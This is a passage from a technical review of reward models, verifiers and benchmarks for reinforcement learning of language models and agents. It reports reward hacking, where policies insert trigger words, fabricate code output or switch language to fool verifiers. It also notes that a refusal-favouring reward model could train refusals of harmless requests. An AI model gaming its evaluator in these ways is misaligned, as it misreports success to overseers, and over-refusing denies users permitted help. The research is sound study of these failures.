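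WebShop also needed a different baseline. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so purchases had an average p of 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46. Every purchase therefore looked bad compared with the average step, and in a pilot run the agent learned to buy less often. Its purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts within three iterations. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. Writing a question and choosing a baseline takes far less work than collecting step labels, but a developer has to know which actions complete the task. Otherwise, plausible scores can train the agent to avoid those actions.

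A simpler evaluator produced worse results than plain GRPO. When Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a rule that credited any valid, unrepeated step that had a visible effect, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 iterations, it succeeded in 11% of familiar rooms, compared with 37% with plain GRPO and 72% with Jev.

### Sampling from before and after

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge for a smaller task. Its method, ProVer, has three stages and works on groups of eight attempts in which one to three succeeded.

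1. A language model compares the shortest successful attempt with the failures and proposes a segment of at most four turns that may have made the difference.
2. The trainer restores the environment to its exact state before the segment, and the current policy plays on from there eight times. It does the same from the state after the segment.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, the trainer adds the difference to the advantage of the segment's tokens.

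Suppose two of eight attempts at the cup task succeed, and the judge proposes the turns in which the agent finds and heats the cup. The policy then succeeds in two of eight continuations from before those turns and in six of eight from after them, a gain of 0.50. ProVer uses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The proposed turns get 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, and the other steps keep 0.75.

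The same kind of continuations produced noisy labels in mathematics. They are better suited to judging an agent's actions, because credit for an action should depend on whether it made the agent more likely to succeed.

Jung and colleagues tested ProVer on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, in which an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the average score across all three benchmarks for policies with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters.

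| Method | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch (the judge labels the steps itself) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The gains over GRPO are 5.4 and 4.3 points, or 9.9% and 7.1% in relative terms. Extra attempts alone brought no improvement. Measuring randomly chosen segments didn't help either, giving the larger policy an average of 59.7, so the judge's choice of segment matters. The judge doesn't have to be very strong, since GPT-5.4-mini, the default, led to better policies than the full GPT-5.4 in all three environments.

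Eight continuations are a small sample. If a useless segment leaves the policy's success rate at 50%, the second set of eight will still contain more successes than the first about 40% of the time, and ProVer will reward the segment. It never subtracts anything when the difference is negative, so these errors do not cancel. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

### The judge's word or the sampled outcome

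| | DM-PRM | ProVer |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the credit | A model's probabilities | Success rates of new continuations |
| Groups it can use | All, including total failures | Those with 1–3 successes in 8 |
| What the environment must provide | A readable log | Exact restoration of earlier states |
| Judge fees per update, ALFWorld | About $0.12 | About $0.04 |
| Judge fees per update, WebShop | About $0.04 | About $0.11 |
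| Effect on training time | Shorter runs on ALFWorld, because attempts end sooner | 10% longer per update on ALFWorld, 62% on SearchQA |

Neither method is expensive at this scale, so the choice depends mainly on which errors a developer can tolerate. A wrong answer from Jev goes straight into the update, while a wrong proposal in ProVer mostly wastes sixteen continuations. ProVer's lead over CriticSearch, which uses the same language model, suggests that it is better to test the model's judgements than to trust them. But to save money, Jung and colleagues applied CriticSearch only to the groups that ProVer can use. This excluded groups in which every attempt failed, where a judge's opinion adds most. Nobody has compared DM-PRM with ProVer directly, and their gains are not comparable because GRPO alone reached 64% in new ALFWorld rooms in one paper and 84% in the other.

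Other methods combine the two kinds of evidence. In Zhong, Luo and colleagues' *ProCAP* (2026), a judge labels each turn, but a fixed cap limits the credit if a program detects a failed action or the judge finds a broken requirement. When every attempt in a group fails, *VH-GPO* (2026) has a second model take over from a state the policy reached, and trains on the correction only if the attempt then succeeds.

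All of this training evidence comes from small policies in simulations. DM-PRM's policy had 1.5 billion parameters and ProVer's had at most 4 billion, and ProVer's larger policy already solved 94% of ALFWorld tasks with plain GRPO. Neither paper tested desktop software, although CUARewardBench has human labels for desktop steps. ProVer also cannot restore a live website or a real customer to an earlier state. DM-PRM needs only a log, but its logs were short, with at most 50 steps and most results cut to a few hundred characters. The judges in Plan-RewardBench became much less accurate on very long trajectories.

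Household and shopping steps are also unusually easy to judge, because one can see whether each step changed anything. On search tasks, *PRO-Step* (2026) compared one model's step labels with a frontier model's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. It was 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. A policy could therefore learn to reason quite differently depending on which of two capable judges was used to train it.

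## How reliable would a shared reward model have to be?

An evaluator that judges 95% of outputs correctly can train one policy well and another badly. Its effect depends on how often the policy succeeds and whether the policy can learn to produce outputs that the evaluator misjudges.

### Random errors

Take an evaluator that accepts a share t of correct responses (its recall, also called the true positive rate) and a share f of wrong ones (its false positive rate). If the policy succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

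tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Suppose the reward model accepts a share t = 95% of correct answers and f = 5% of wrong ones, and the policy improves from 20% to 30% success. The expected reward rises from 0.23 to 0.32, a gain of 0.09, where a perfect check would give 0.10. The errors multiply the gain by t − f, known as Youden's index, which is 0.9 here, but more correct answers still bring more reward. If t equals f, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if t is smaller than f, training favours wrong answers.

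The constant f has no effect on training, because the algorithms subtract the average reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels any uniform change of scale. Random mistakes do have an effect, because they add to the spread that GRPO divides by. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

(t − f) / √(q(1 − q))

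where q is the expected reward from the first formula. If the policy succeeds half the time, the evaluator in the example gives a gap of 1.8, compared with 2.0 for a perfect check. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time, the gap is 3.6, compared with 7.1. The same evaluator therefore loses a tenth of the signal on the easier task and half of it on the harder one.

### When success is rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts at tasks that it completes 2% of the time. The evaluator rewards 190 of the 200 successes and 490 of the 9,800 failures. Only 190 of the 680 rewarded attempts, or 28%, are correct. The table repeats this calculation for other success rates. Its last column gives the false positive rate at which 95% of rewarded attempts would be correct.

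| Policy's success rate | Rewarded attempts that are correct | GRPO signal, compared with a perfect check | False positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 86% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 68% | 78% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 28% | 50% | 0.1% |

If only 28% of rewarded attempts are correct, rejection sampling is harmed most, because 72% of the fine-tuning data would be wrong. The problem affects GRPO less, because each correct attempt has a 95% chance of a reward and each wrong one only 5%, so correct behaviour becomes more likely over many updates.

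But each update uses a small group of attempts. With eight attempts per task, only 15% of groups contain a correct one. In another 29%, all eight are wrong and the evaluator accepts at least one of them. A perfect evaluator would give every attempt in those groups an advantage of zero. When this evaluator accepts exactly one of the eight, that wrong attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that a pass/fail reward can produce in a group of eight.

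Ordinary chat rarely has this problem, because many of a policy's responses are acceptable and the evaluator only has to prefer the better ones. InstructGPT's reward models predicted labellers' choices only about 70% of the time, but training with them still produced a much better assistant.

Successes are rarer in agent tasks, and the evaluators often have worse error rates too. The desktop judge GLM-4.5V, with its stricter prompt, accepted 77% of successful attempts and 17% of failed ones. If an agent completed a task 2% of the time, only about 8% of the attempts this judge accepted would be successes. The customer-service judge based on GPT-4.1-mini passed nearly every episode, successful or not, so its t − f was only 0.06.

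### Errors that the policy can influence

So far t and f have been constants. If changes in the policy also change the error rates, a small training step changes the expected reward by

(t − f) × change in p + p × change in t + (1 − p) × change in f

The first term is the shrunken signal described earlier. The second rewards the policy for making its correct answers more likely to be accepted, for example by writing them in a notation the verifier can parse. The third rewards it for making its wrong answers more likely to be accepted. At a success rate of 2%, raising real success by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the expected reward, while raising the false-positive rate by the same amount adds 0.98. On a hard task, then, the policy can gain slightly more reward from fooling the evaluator than from succeeding.

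The average error rates are not enough to predict whether this will happen. Suppose f is 5% because the evaluator accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, rejects all other wrong answers, and 5% of wrong answers contain the phrase. An answer with the phrase always earns the reward, while a correct answer without it earns the reward 95% of the time. Training now favours the phrase, even though t and f are the same as in the earlier example.

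### Experiments with known errors

Researchers have tested both parts of this argument by corrupting an accurate check in a controlled way. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| t − f | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
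|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the order the derivation predicts, including the collapse when t − f turns negative. The two settings with t − f = 0.3 differ because of GRPO's normalisation. At the starting success rate, the formula gives an advantage gap of about 1.6 for the evaluator whose only errors are rejecting correct programs, and about 0.7 for the one whose only errors are accepting wrong programs.

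Rad and colleagues argue that random errors slow training without changing where it ends up. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to confirm this. The claim also fails in theory once trainers add a KL penalty, because the errors weaken the effect of the reward but not the penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise proves that a policy trained on noisy rewards improves on its starting point but settles at a strictly worse level than one trained on clean rewards.

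Errors at the same rate can also do different amounts of damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on simple Python problems and flipped 10% of the results. The best validation score was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 when they flipped the results of whole groups together, 0.864 when they flipped individual responses, and 0.854 when they flipped individual tests. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it but leaves the other 90% of updates correct, whereas flipping individual responses scrambles the order within a group.

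With whole-group flips, the loss stayed within one point up to a 20% error rate and was about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up again, whereas a real verifier with a wrong reference answer would make the same mistake every time.

Some policies tolerate much less noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although t − f is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

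I would not rely much on the Qwen result. In another study in the review, a related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, possibly because the problems were already in its training data. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that a policy can influence. They trained policies to add and subtract long decimals while the verifier made one specific kind of mistake. Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one policy simply learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector.

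Wrongful acceptances did more harm. One verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, respectively, compared with 85.6% for an exact check. A policy can write "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but once every response contains the word, they all earn the reward and learning stops. The policy worked in the word "python" by writing imitation code with an invented output, so training made its arithmetic worse.

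A verifier with a lower error rate could even produce a worse policy. When the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues halved that range by accepting errors on only one side, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because it learned to overestimate or underestimate. Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers mostly disappeared during training, so a weakness does no harm if the policy almost never encounters it.

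Errors in real test suites can be harmless too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

No source sets an agreed threshold for reliability. Gupta and Joshi recommend what researchers should measure and report, but no minimum. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish one. The closest thing to a threshold in the review comes from judges that compare answers with a reference. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it, but these results come from one set of tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verification errors affect the training of agents, where a threshold would matter most.

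### Which measure suits which use

When an evaluator outputs a score, t and f depend on the threshold for accepting a response. Four other measures describe this kind of evaluator, which can do well on one and badly on another.

**Ranking accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Benchmarks usually compare responses to the same prompt.

**AUC** is the area under the curve that plots t against f as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose an evaluator gives the right and wrong answers to an easy question 0.9 and 0.7, and those to a hard question 0.5 and 0.3. It ranks the answers to each question correctly, but the wrong answer to the easy question outscores the right answer to the hard one. Its AUC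 over both questions is therefore 0.75, and no threshold would accept both right answers and reject both wrong ones.

**Calibration error** measures how far scores are from true probabilities. The usual method sorts responses into bins by score and computes

calibration error = Σ (share of responses in the bin) × |average score − share correct|

If an evaluator gives 100 responses a score of 0.8 and 60 of them are correct, the calibration error for that bin is 0.2. Good calibration alone doesn't make an evaluator useful for training. On a task with a 2% success rate, an evaluator that gives every attempt 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate successes from failures.

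**Consistency on ties** is the share of equally good pairs that get equal scores, or scores within a small tolerance.

| Use of the score | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Keeping the best of several attempts | Ranking accuracy within a prompt |
| Training with GRPO | Ranking accuracy within a prompt, and consistency on ties |
| Accepting or rejecting attempts at many different tasks | AUC, and few false positives at the chosen threshold |
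| Deciding which verdicts a person should check | Calibration |

A verifier with a high AUC can still produce too many false positives for hard tasks, because AUC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier depends on how the verifier behaves when its false positive rate is close to zero.

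A shared reward model would have to do well on all four measures unless its developers limit how they use its scores. For example, training only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt removes much of the need for calibration.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Even perfect ranking accuracy does not guarantee useful training. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the size of an update also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this distance by reward variance, half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy.

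They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. An evaluator that scores the policy's likely responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may rank them perfectly but still provide almost no signal.

To test this, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of one reward model, ArmoRM, as the true rewards. They then made a version that ranked every response the same way but with smaller differences between scores. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly when trained with this version than with reward models that ranked only 59–66% of its response pairs correctly but separated their scores more widely. Across all the reward models, variance correlated with true improvement after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts) at 0.83,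 and an average of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94.

The advantage of the less accurate models was temporary, because with longer training true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. For best-of-N, where only the ranking of responses matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

The main experiments also used an algorithm that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does both, so rewards of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 would give the same advantages as rewards of 3, 2 and 1. That should remove much of the problem, but it amplifies meaningless differences as much as meaningful ones.

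The result matters for sharing a reward model because variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model can separate one policy's outputs well but give nearly the same score to all of another's, because the two policies may write different responses. Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model can differ between policies, and found the same in experiments with four public reward models and policies from two families.

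### Scores that separate equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, accept that variance in reward matters but argue that its source matters more. The policy learns something useful when good responses are scored differently from bad ones, but it picks up the reward model's quirks when equally good responses get different scores.

For example, the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The Skywork V1 reward model gave the men's singles champion, Novak Djokovic, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win.

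Suppose a policy gives four answers, Djokovic, Barbora Strýcová, Hsieh Su-wei and Juan Sebastián Cabal, and all are correct because each was a winner. An exact check would give all four the same reward, so the policy would not be updated. Skywork's scores of −1.3, −1.7, −8.2 and −15.4 become GRPO advantages of about +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5, so the policy learns to avoid a correct answer.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set margin, and using the group's rank as the reward. To estimate how uncertain each score is, they run the reward model four times on each response, each time with a random 2% of its internal signals switched off, and measure how much the scores vary. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it makes GRPO about 15% slower.

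On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, grouping raised one reward model's consistency on ties from 41.4% to 78.5%, but lowered the share of good–bad pairs that the model separated, from 97.0% to 82.6%. Both changes were smaller for Skywork V1, whose consistency on ties rose from 42.4% to 52.5% while its share of separated pairs fell from 99.2% to 97.4%.

The training results favour grouping. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, then tested it on three benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following. Grouped rewards did better than raw scores in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no significant difference.

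The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the 14 results is a fall from 51.6 to 33.4 in mathematics with Skywork V2. It counts as no difference only because one of the three runs failed, which made the average very uncertain. The researchers attribute that failure to the policy answering the example questions in its prompt, which also happened with raw scores. Grouping looks like a sensible precaution for open-ended tasks, where many answers are equally good, but it adds nothing to an exact check, whose rewards already fall into two groups.

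### What sharing does to the risk

Suppose a developer trains ten policies, each with its own evaluator, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of a serious defect. If the defects are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one policy is affected and a one in ten billion chance that all ten are. If the policies instead share one evaluator with the same 10% chance of a defect, there is a 90% chance that none are affected and a 10% chance that all ten are. Sharing therefore makes problems less likely but much more widespread, while the average number of affected policies stays at one.

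In practice, separate evaluators are not that independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading language-model judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Many evaluators start from the same few base models and learn from similar data, so ten of them may protect a developer less than ten independent evaluators would. Agreement between such evaluators is also weak evidence that they are right. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compared several kinds of error under a standard noise correction. The risk of error in the selected outputs was highest, at 0.109, when two verifiers made correlated mistakes, compared with 0.084 for symmetric random errors.

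The argument for sharing a reward model is that one audit and one repair also benefit every policy trained with it. Auditing to the reliability that hard tasks require takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an evaluator's false positive rate is below 0.1%, an auditor must test it on about 3,000 wrong outputs and find that it rejects all of them. Auditing ten separate evaluators this way would take about 30,000.

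A shared evaluator saves more auditing when it scores many policies on one kind of task than when it scores many kinds of task. If it scores ten kinds of task, the auditor still needs 3,000 wrong outputs of each kind, since a low error rate on proofs is little evidence of a low error rate on refunds. If it scores ten policies on one kind of task, the auditor can reuse much of the audit but still has to check the evaluator on each new policy's outputs, because its error rate can differ between policies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier working without reference answers accepted 32% of a weak model's errors and 83% of a strong model's.

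Repairing a faulty evaluator improves every later training run, but policies already trained with the faulty version keep what they learned from it until the developer retrains them. The repair may also change scores on tasks where the evaluator had worked well, so the developer has to retest it on all of them.

Developers can reduce the risk of a shared defect by using a second, independent source of reward for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tried this by switching regularly between the faulty verifier and an exact one. Using the exact verifier in one step out of ten was enough to get past the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step.

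## How are reward models tested?

Most public tests of reward models measure ranking accuracy, which is the easiest measure to collect. Each test item has a prompt, a better response, usually labelled "chosen", and a worse one, labelled "rejected". The reward model scores both responses, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen one higher. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, made this the standard test with *RewardBench* (2024), a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the rejected responses have a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement.

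Several design choices affect what a high score on a reward model test means. If the prompts come from well-known benchmarks, the reward model may have seen them in training. If people choose the better response, the test measures agreement with their taste, and the labels reflect their disagreements, whereas a test with an answer key measures correctness. Random guessing picks the right response half the time when there is one wrong response and a quarter of the time when there are three. If the better responses also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, a reward model can score well by preferring length or formatting.

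### RewardBench 2 as an example

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that users had typed into a chatbot, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 common benchmarks. The responses came from people and 20 models. This variety matters because the team found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

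In five of the six domains, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no errors | Two language models that had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | Its answer is correct | A majority of models' answers, then a manual check |
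| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a model should decline | A language model with rubrics |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one | Nobody, because the altered prompt makes the others wrong |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | The researchers |

A typical Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model's score on Ties depends on two conditions. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 6, green 5, violet 2 and pink 1. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because the right answers are spread over 4 points and violet scores only 1 point higher than pink.

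Some domains test less than their names suggest. In the Safety domain, for example, the right response always declines the request and the three wrong ones comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would therefore score close to 100%, but it would train a policy to refuse harmless requests too. The first RewardBench, by contrast, included some harmless requests that a model should answer.

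One problem with the Factuality labels is that GPT-4o helped produce them by judging responses for accuracy, yet the same version of GPT-4o later scored only 56.8% when tested on that domain. Its judgments evidently depend a lot on the wording of the prompt.

### What the scores show

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Much of the drop probably comes from the new format, in which the correct response must beat three wrong ones instead of one, though Malik and colleagues present it as a sign of harder data. If errors were independent, a model that scores the correct response above a wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three 73% of the time (0.9³).

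Results for RRM-32B, a generative reward model, fit this explanation. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned RewardBench 2 into pairs and measured an accuracy of 88.5%. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the original format and measured 70.1%, close to the 69% that the same calculation predicts.

The scores also vary widely between domains. In the table, the first three models' scores come from Malik and colleagues, and the last two models' scores come from published results collected in *VERA* (2026). LMUnit is a judge that checks responses against short written criteria.

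| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | GPT-4.1 | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 65.7 | 76.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 55.3 | 37.5 | 39.7 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 81.1 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 96.9 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 86.7 | 91.7 | 73.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
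| Ties | 83.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| **Average** | 77.2 | 75.3 | 72.3 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Precise instruction following is the weakest domain for every model in the table. *BiArbiter* (November 2026) reports the same pattern for a new 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 95.6% on Focus and 44.4% on precise instructions. Yet a short program can check whether a response contains the letter u, and programs like this supplied the labels. This is a good reason to use exact checks wherever they exist, even if a learned evaluator handles everything else.

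Average scores have risen since 2025. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 84.1 for the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 81.1 for Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary language model prompted to judge. Qwen3.5-27B reached 85.0 with their own method, Skill-RM, in which the judge follows a written procedure and can consult a library of rubrics and checking tools. It reached 86.0 with additional criteria for individual examples, but the other models did not receive those criteria. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which lists results for 188 models, marks the benchmark as not yet saturated. These comparisons omit the strongest language models of late 2026, so the best current judges may score higher.

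A one-point lead on tests like these is weak evidence that one reward model is better than another. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, changing only the batch size (the number of responses processed at once) moved a reward model's accuracy on the same 985 pairs from 76.4% to 77.6%. The post puts the unavoidable error on most results at 1–3%. Small domains add sampling error, which is about eight points either way for the 160 precise-instruction prompts.

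The average can also hide a large drop in one domain. In *VERA*, further training on preference judgements raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's average on RewardBench 2 from 67.1 to 67.4, while its accuracy on Safety fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. Training on another 900 pairs brought Safety accuracy back up to 78.6% on held-out prompts, but lowered the judge's score on a separate test of preferences by two points. The developer of a shared reward model would face this problem with every update.

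Broader training data can help, though. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preferences, one better for factuality and the other for focus and safety. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 64 when trained on either collection alone and 73.3 when trained on both. Combining the collections also worked better than using either alone for every other base model on which they tried all three options.

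### Style, wording and human choices

RewardBench 2 does little to separate substance from style. RM-Bench, which *RightDiff* (2026) and many other recent papers use, was designed to do so. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct response and one with a subtle error, and both come in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Matching each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt.

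| | Wrong response is short | Wrong response is detailed | Wrong response is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right response is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right response is detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right response is detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 of 88.9% on easy pairs, 71.9% on normal pairs and 42.1% on hard pairs, in which the wrong response looks more impressive. The model does worse than guessing on the hard pairs, even though it was within two points of the top of the RewardBench 2 table in 2025. A policy trained against it could gain more reward from adding headings than from correcting a mistake. This weakness seems fixable, since the best model in the newer Skywork series scores 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5% on the same three groups.

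Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has separate parts for preference and correctness. As *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it, the preference part contains 16,038 pairs labelled with human choices. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from existing benchmarks of mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following, with 32 responses to each. This many responses let a tester simulate best-of-N and see whether the selected answers keep improving as N grows.

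Even strong judges score low on the preference part. Lai and colleagues measured 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.7% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Human labellers often disagree, as InstructGPT's did, so much of the gap to 100% may be impossible to close. A judge could also lose points for preferring a correct answer to a more likeable one.

RMB, another test from 2024, covers 49 realistic scenarios and separates helpfulness from harmlessness. It introduced a best-of-N format in which the reward model has to rank the best response above all the others. JudgeBench uses pairs in which one response is objectively more correct, rather than better as a matter of taste.

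ReWordBench, from researchers at Meta, tests whether a reward model's judgment stays the same when the wording of its input changes in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as added typos. This matters for training because a policy can learn to use any rewording that raises its score.

### Whose preference?

All of these tests assume that one response is better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) drops this assumption. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four acceptable responses in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Each response then got its own new prompt, worded so that only that response would suit it.

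One task is to define armed robbery. A terse, formal response fits a prompt that requests a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. The reward model has to pick the right response for each prompt, so it can't succeed by always preferring the same style. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the model ranks the responses the same way when only the wording changes.

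The best of 24 models picked the right response out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best accuracy on pairs was 69.97%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, scored 46.6% on the four-way test. These results suggest that current reward models are better at recognizing what a good response usually looks like than at working out from the prompt what a particular user wants. However, the labels are less certain than those for mathematics, because language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, and people inspected only a random 20% of the tasks.

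RMGAP also shows how much a model's score depends on the judging method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 20.0%, worse than guessing, when it rated each response separately, and 43.8% with a method modelled on learned verifiers. The low score probably comes from ties, since a judge that gives marks out of ten often gives several responses the same mark, and RMGAP counts that as a failure.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can judge how well a response fits an individual user. It uses 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that addressed the points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the responses covered the points, giving the first kind 4.8–4.9 out of 5 and the second kind 1.4–1.5. The highest accuracy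 at picking the response that addressed the points was 75.94%, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development.

This figure is weaker evidence about personalisation than it seems, because Ma and colleagues left the user's history out of the reward models' input in the main test. They left it out because standard reward models are not trained to use such histories and did worse when given them. The models therefore had to predict the preferences of an unknown user. They could also do this partly by judging general quality, since annotators rated the rejected responses as less helpful too (4.3–4.6, against 4.9–5.0 for the chosen ones). Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation did no better, with a best score of 67.6%.

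### Right for the right reasons

A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response sympathises and offers advice in bullet points, while the other gives a cold explanation of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to read. It gets full credit in an accuracy test, but in training it might well reward bullet points in responses that show no sympathy.

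Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it in three steps.

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation of why the chosen response is better. Where human reviews exist, it combines them into one explanation.
2. The judge under test compares the two responses and explains its verdict.
3. Gemini 3 Pro checks whether the judge's explanation identifies the differences that matter in the reference.

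The spurious correctness rate is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check. The table compares two judges on PPE's preference pairs, a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reviews.

| Test | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | RRM-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: right for a wrong reason | RRM-32B: right for a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
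| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
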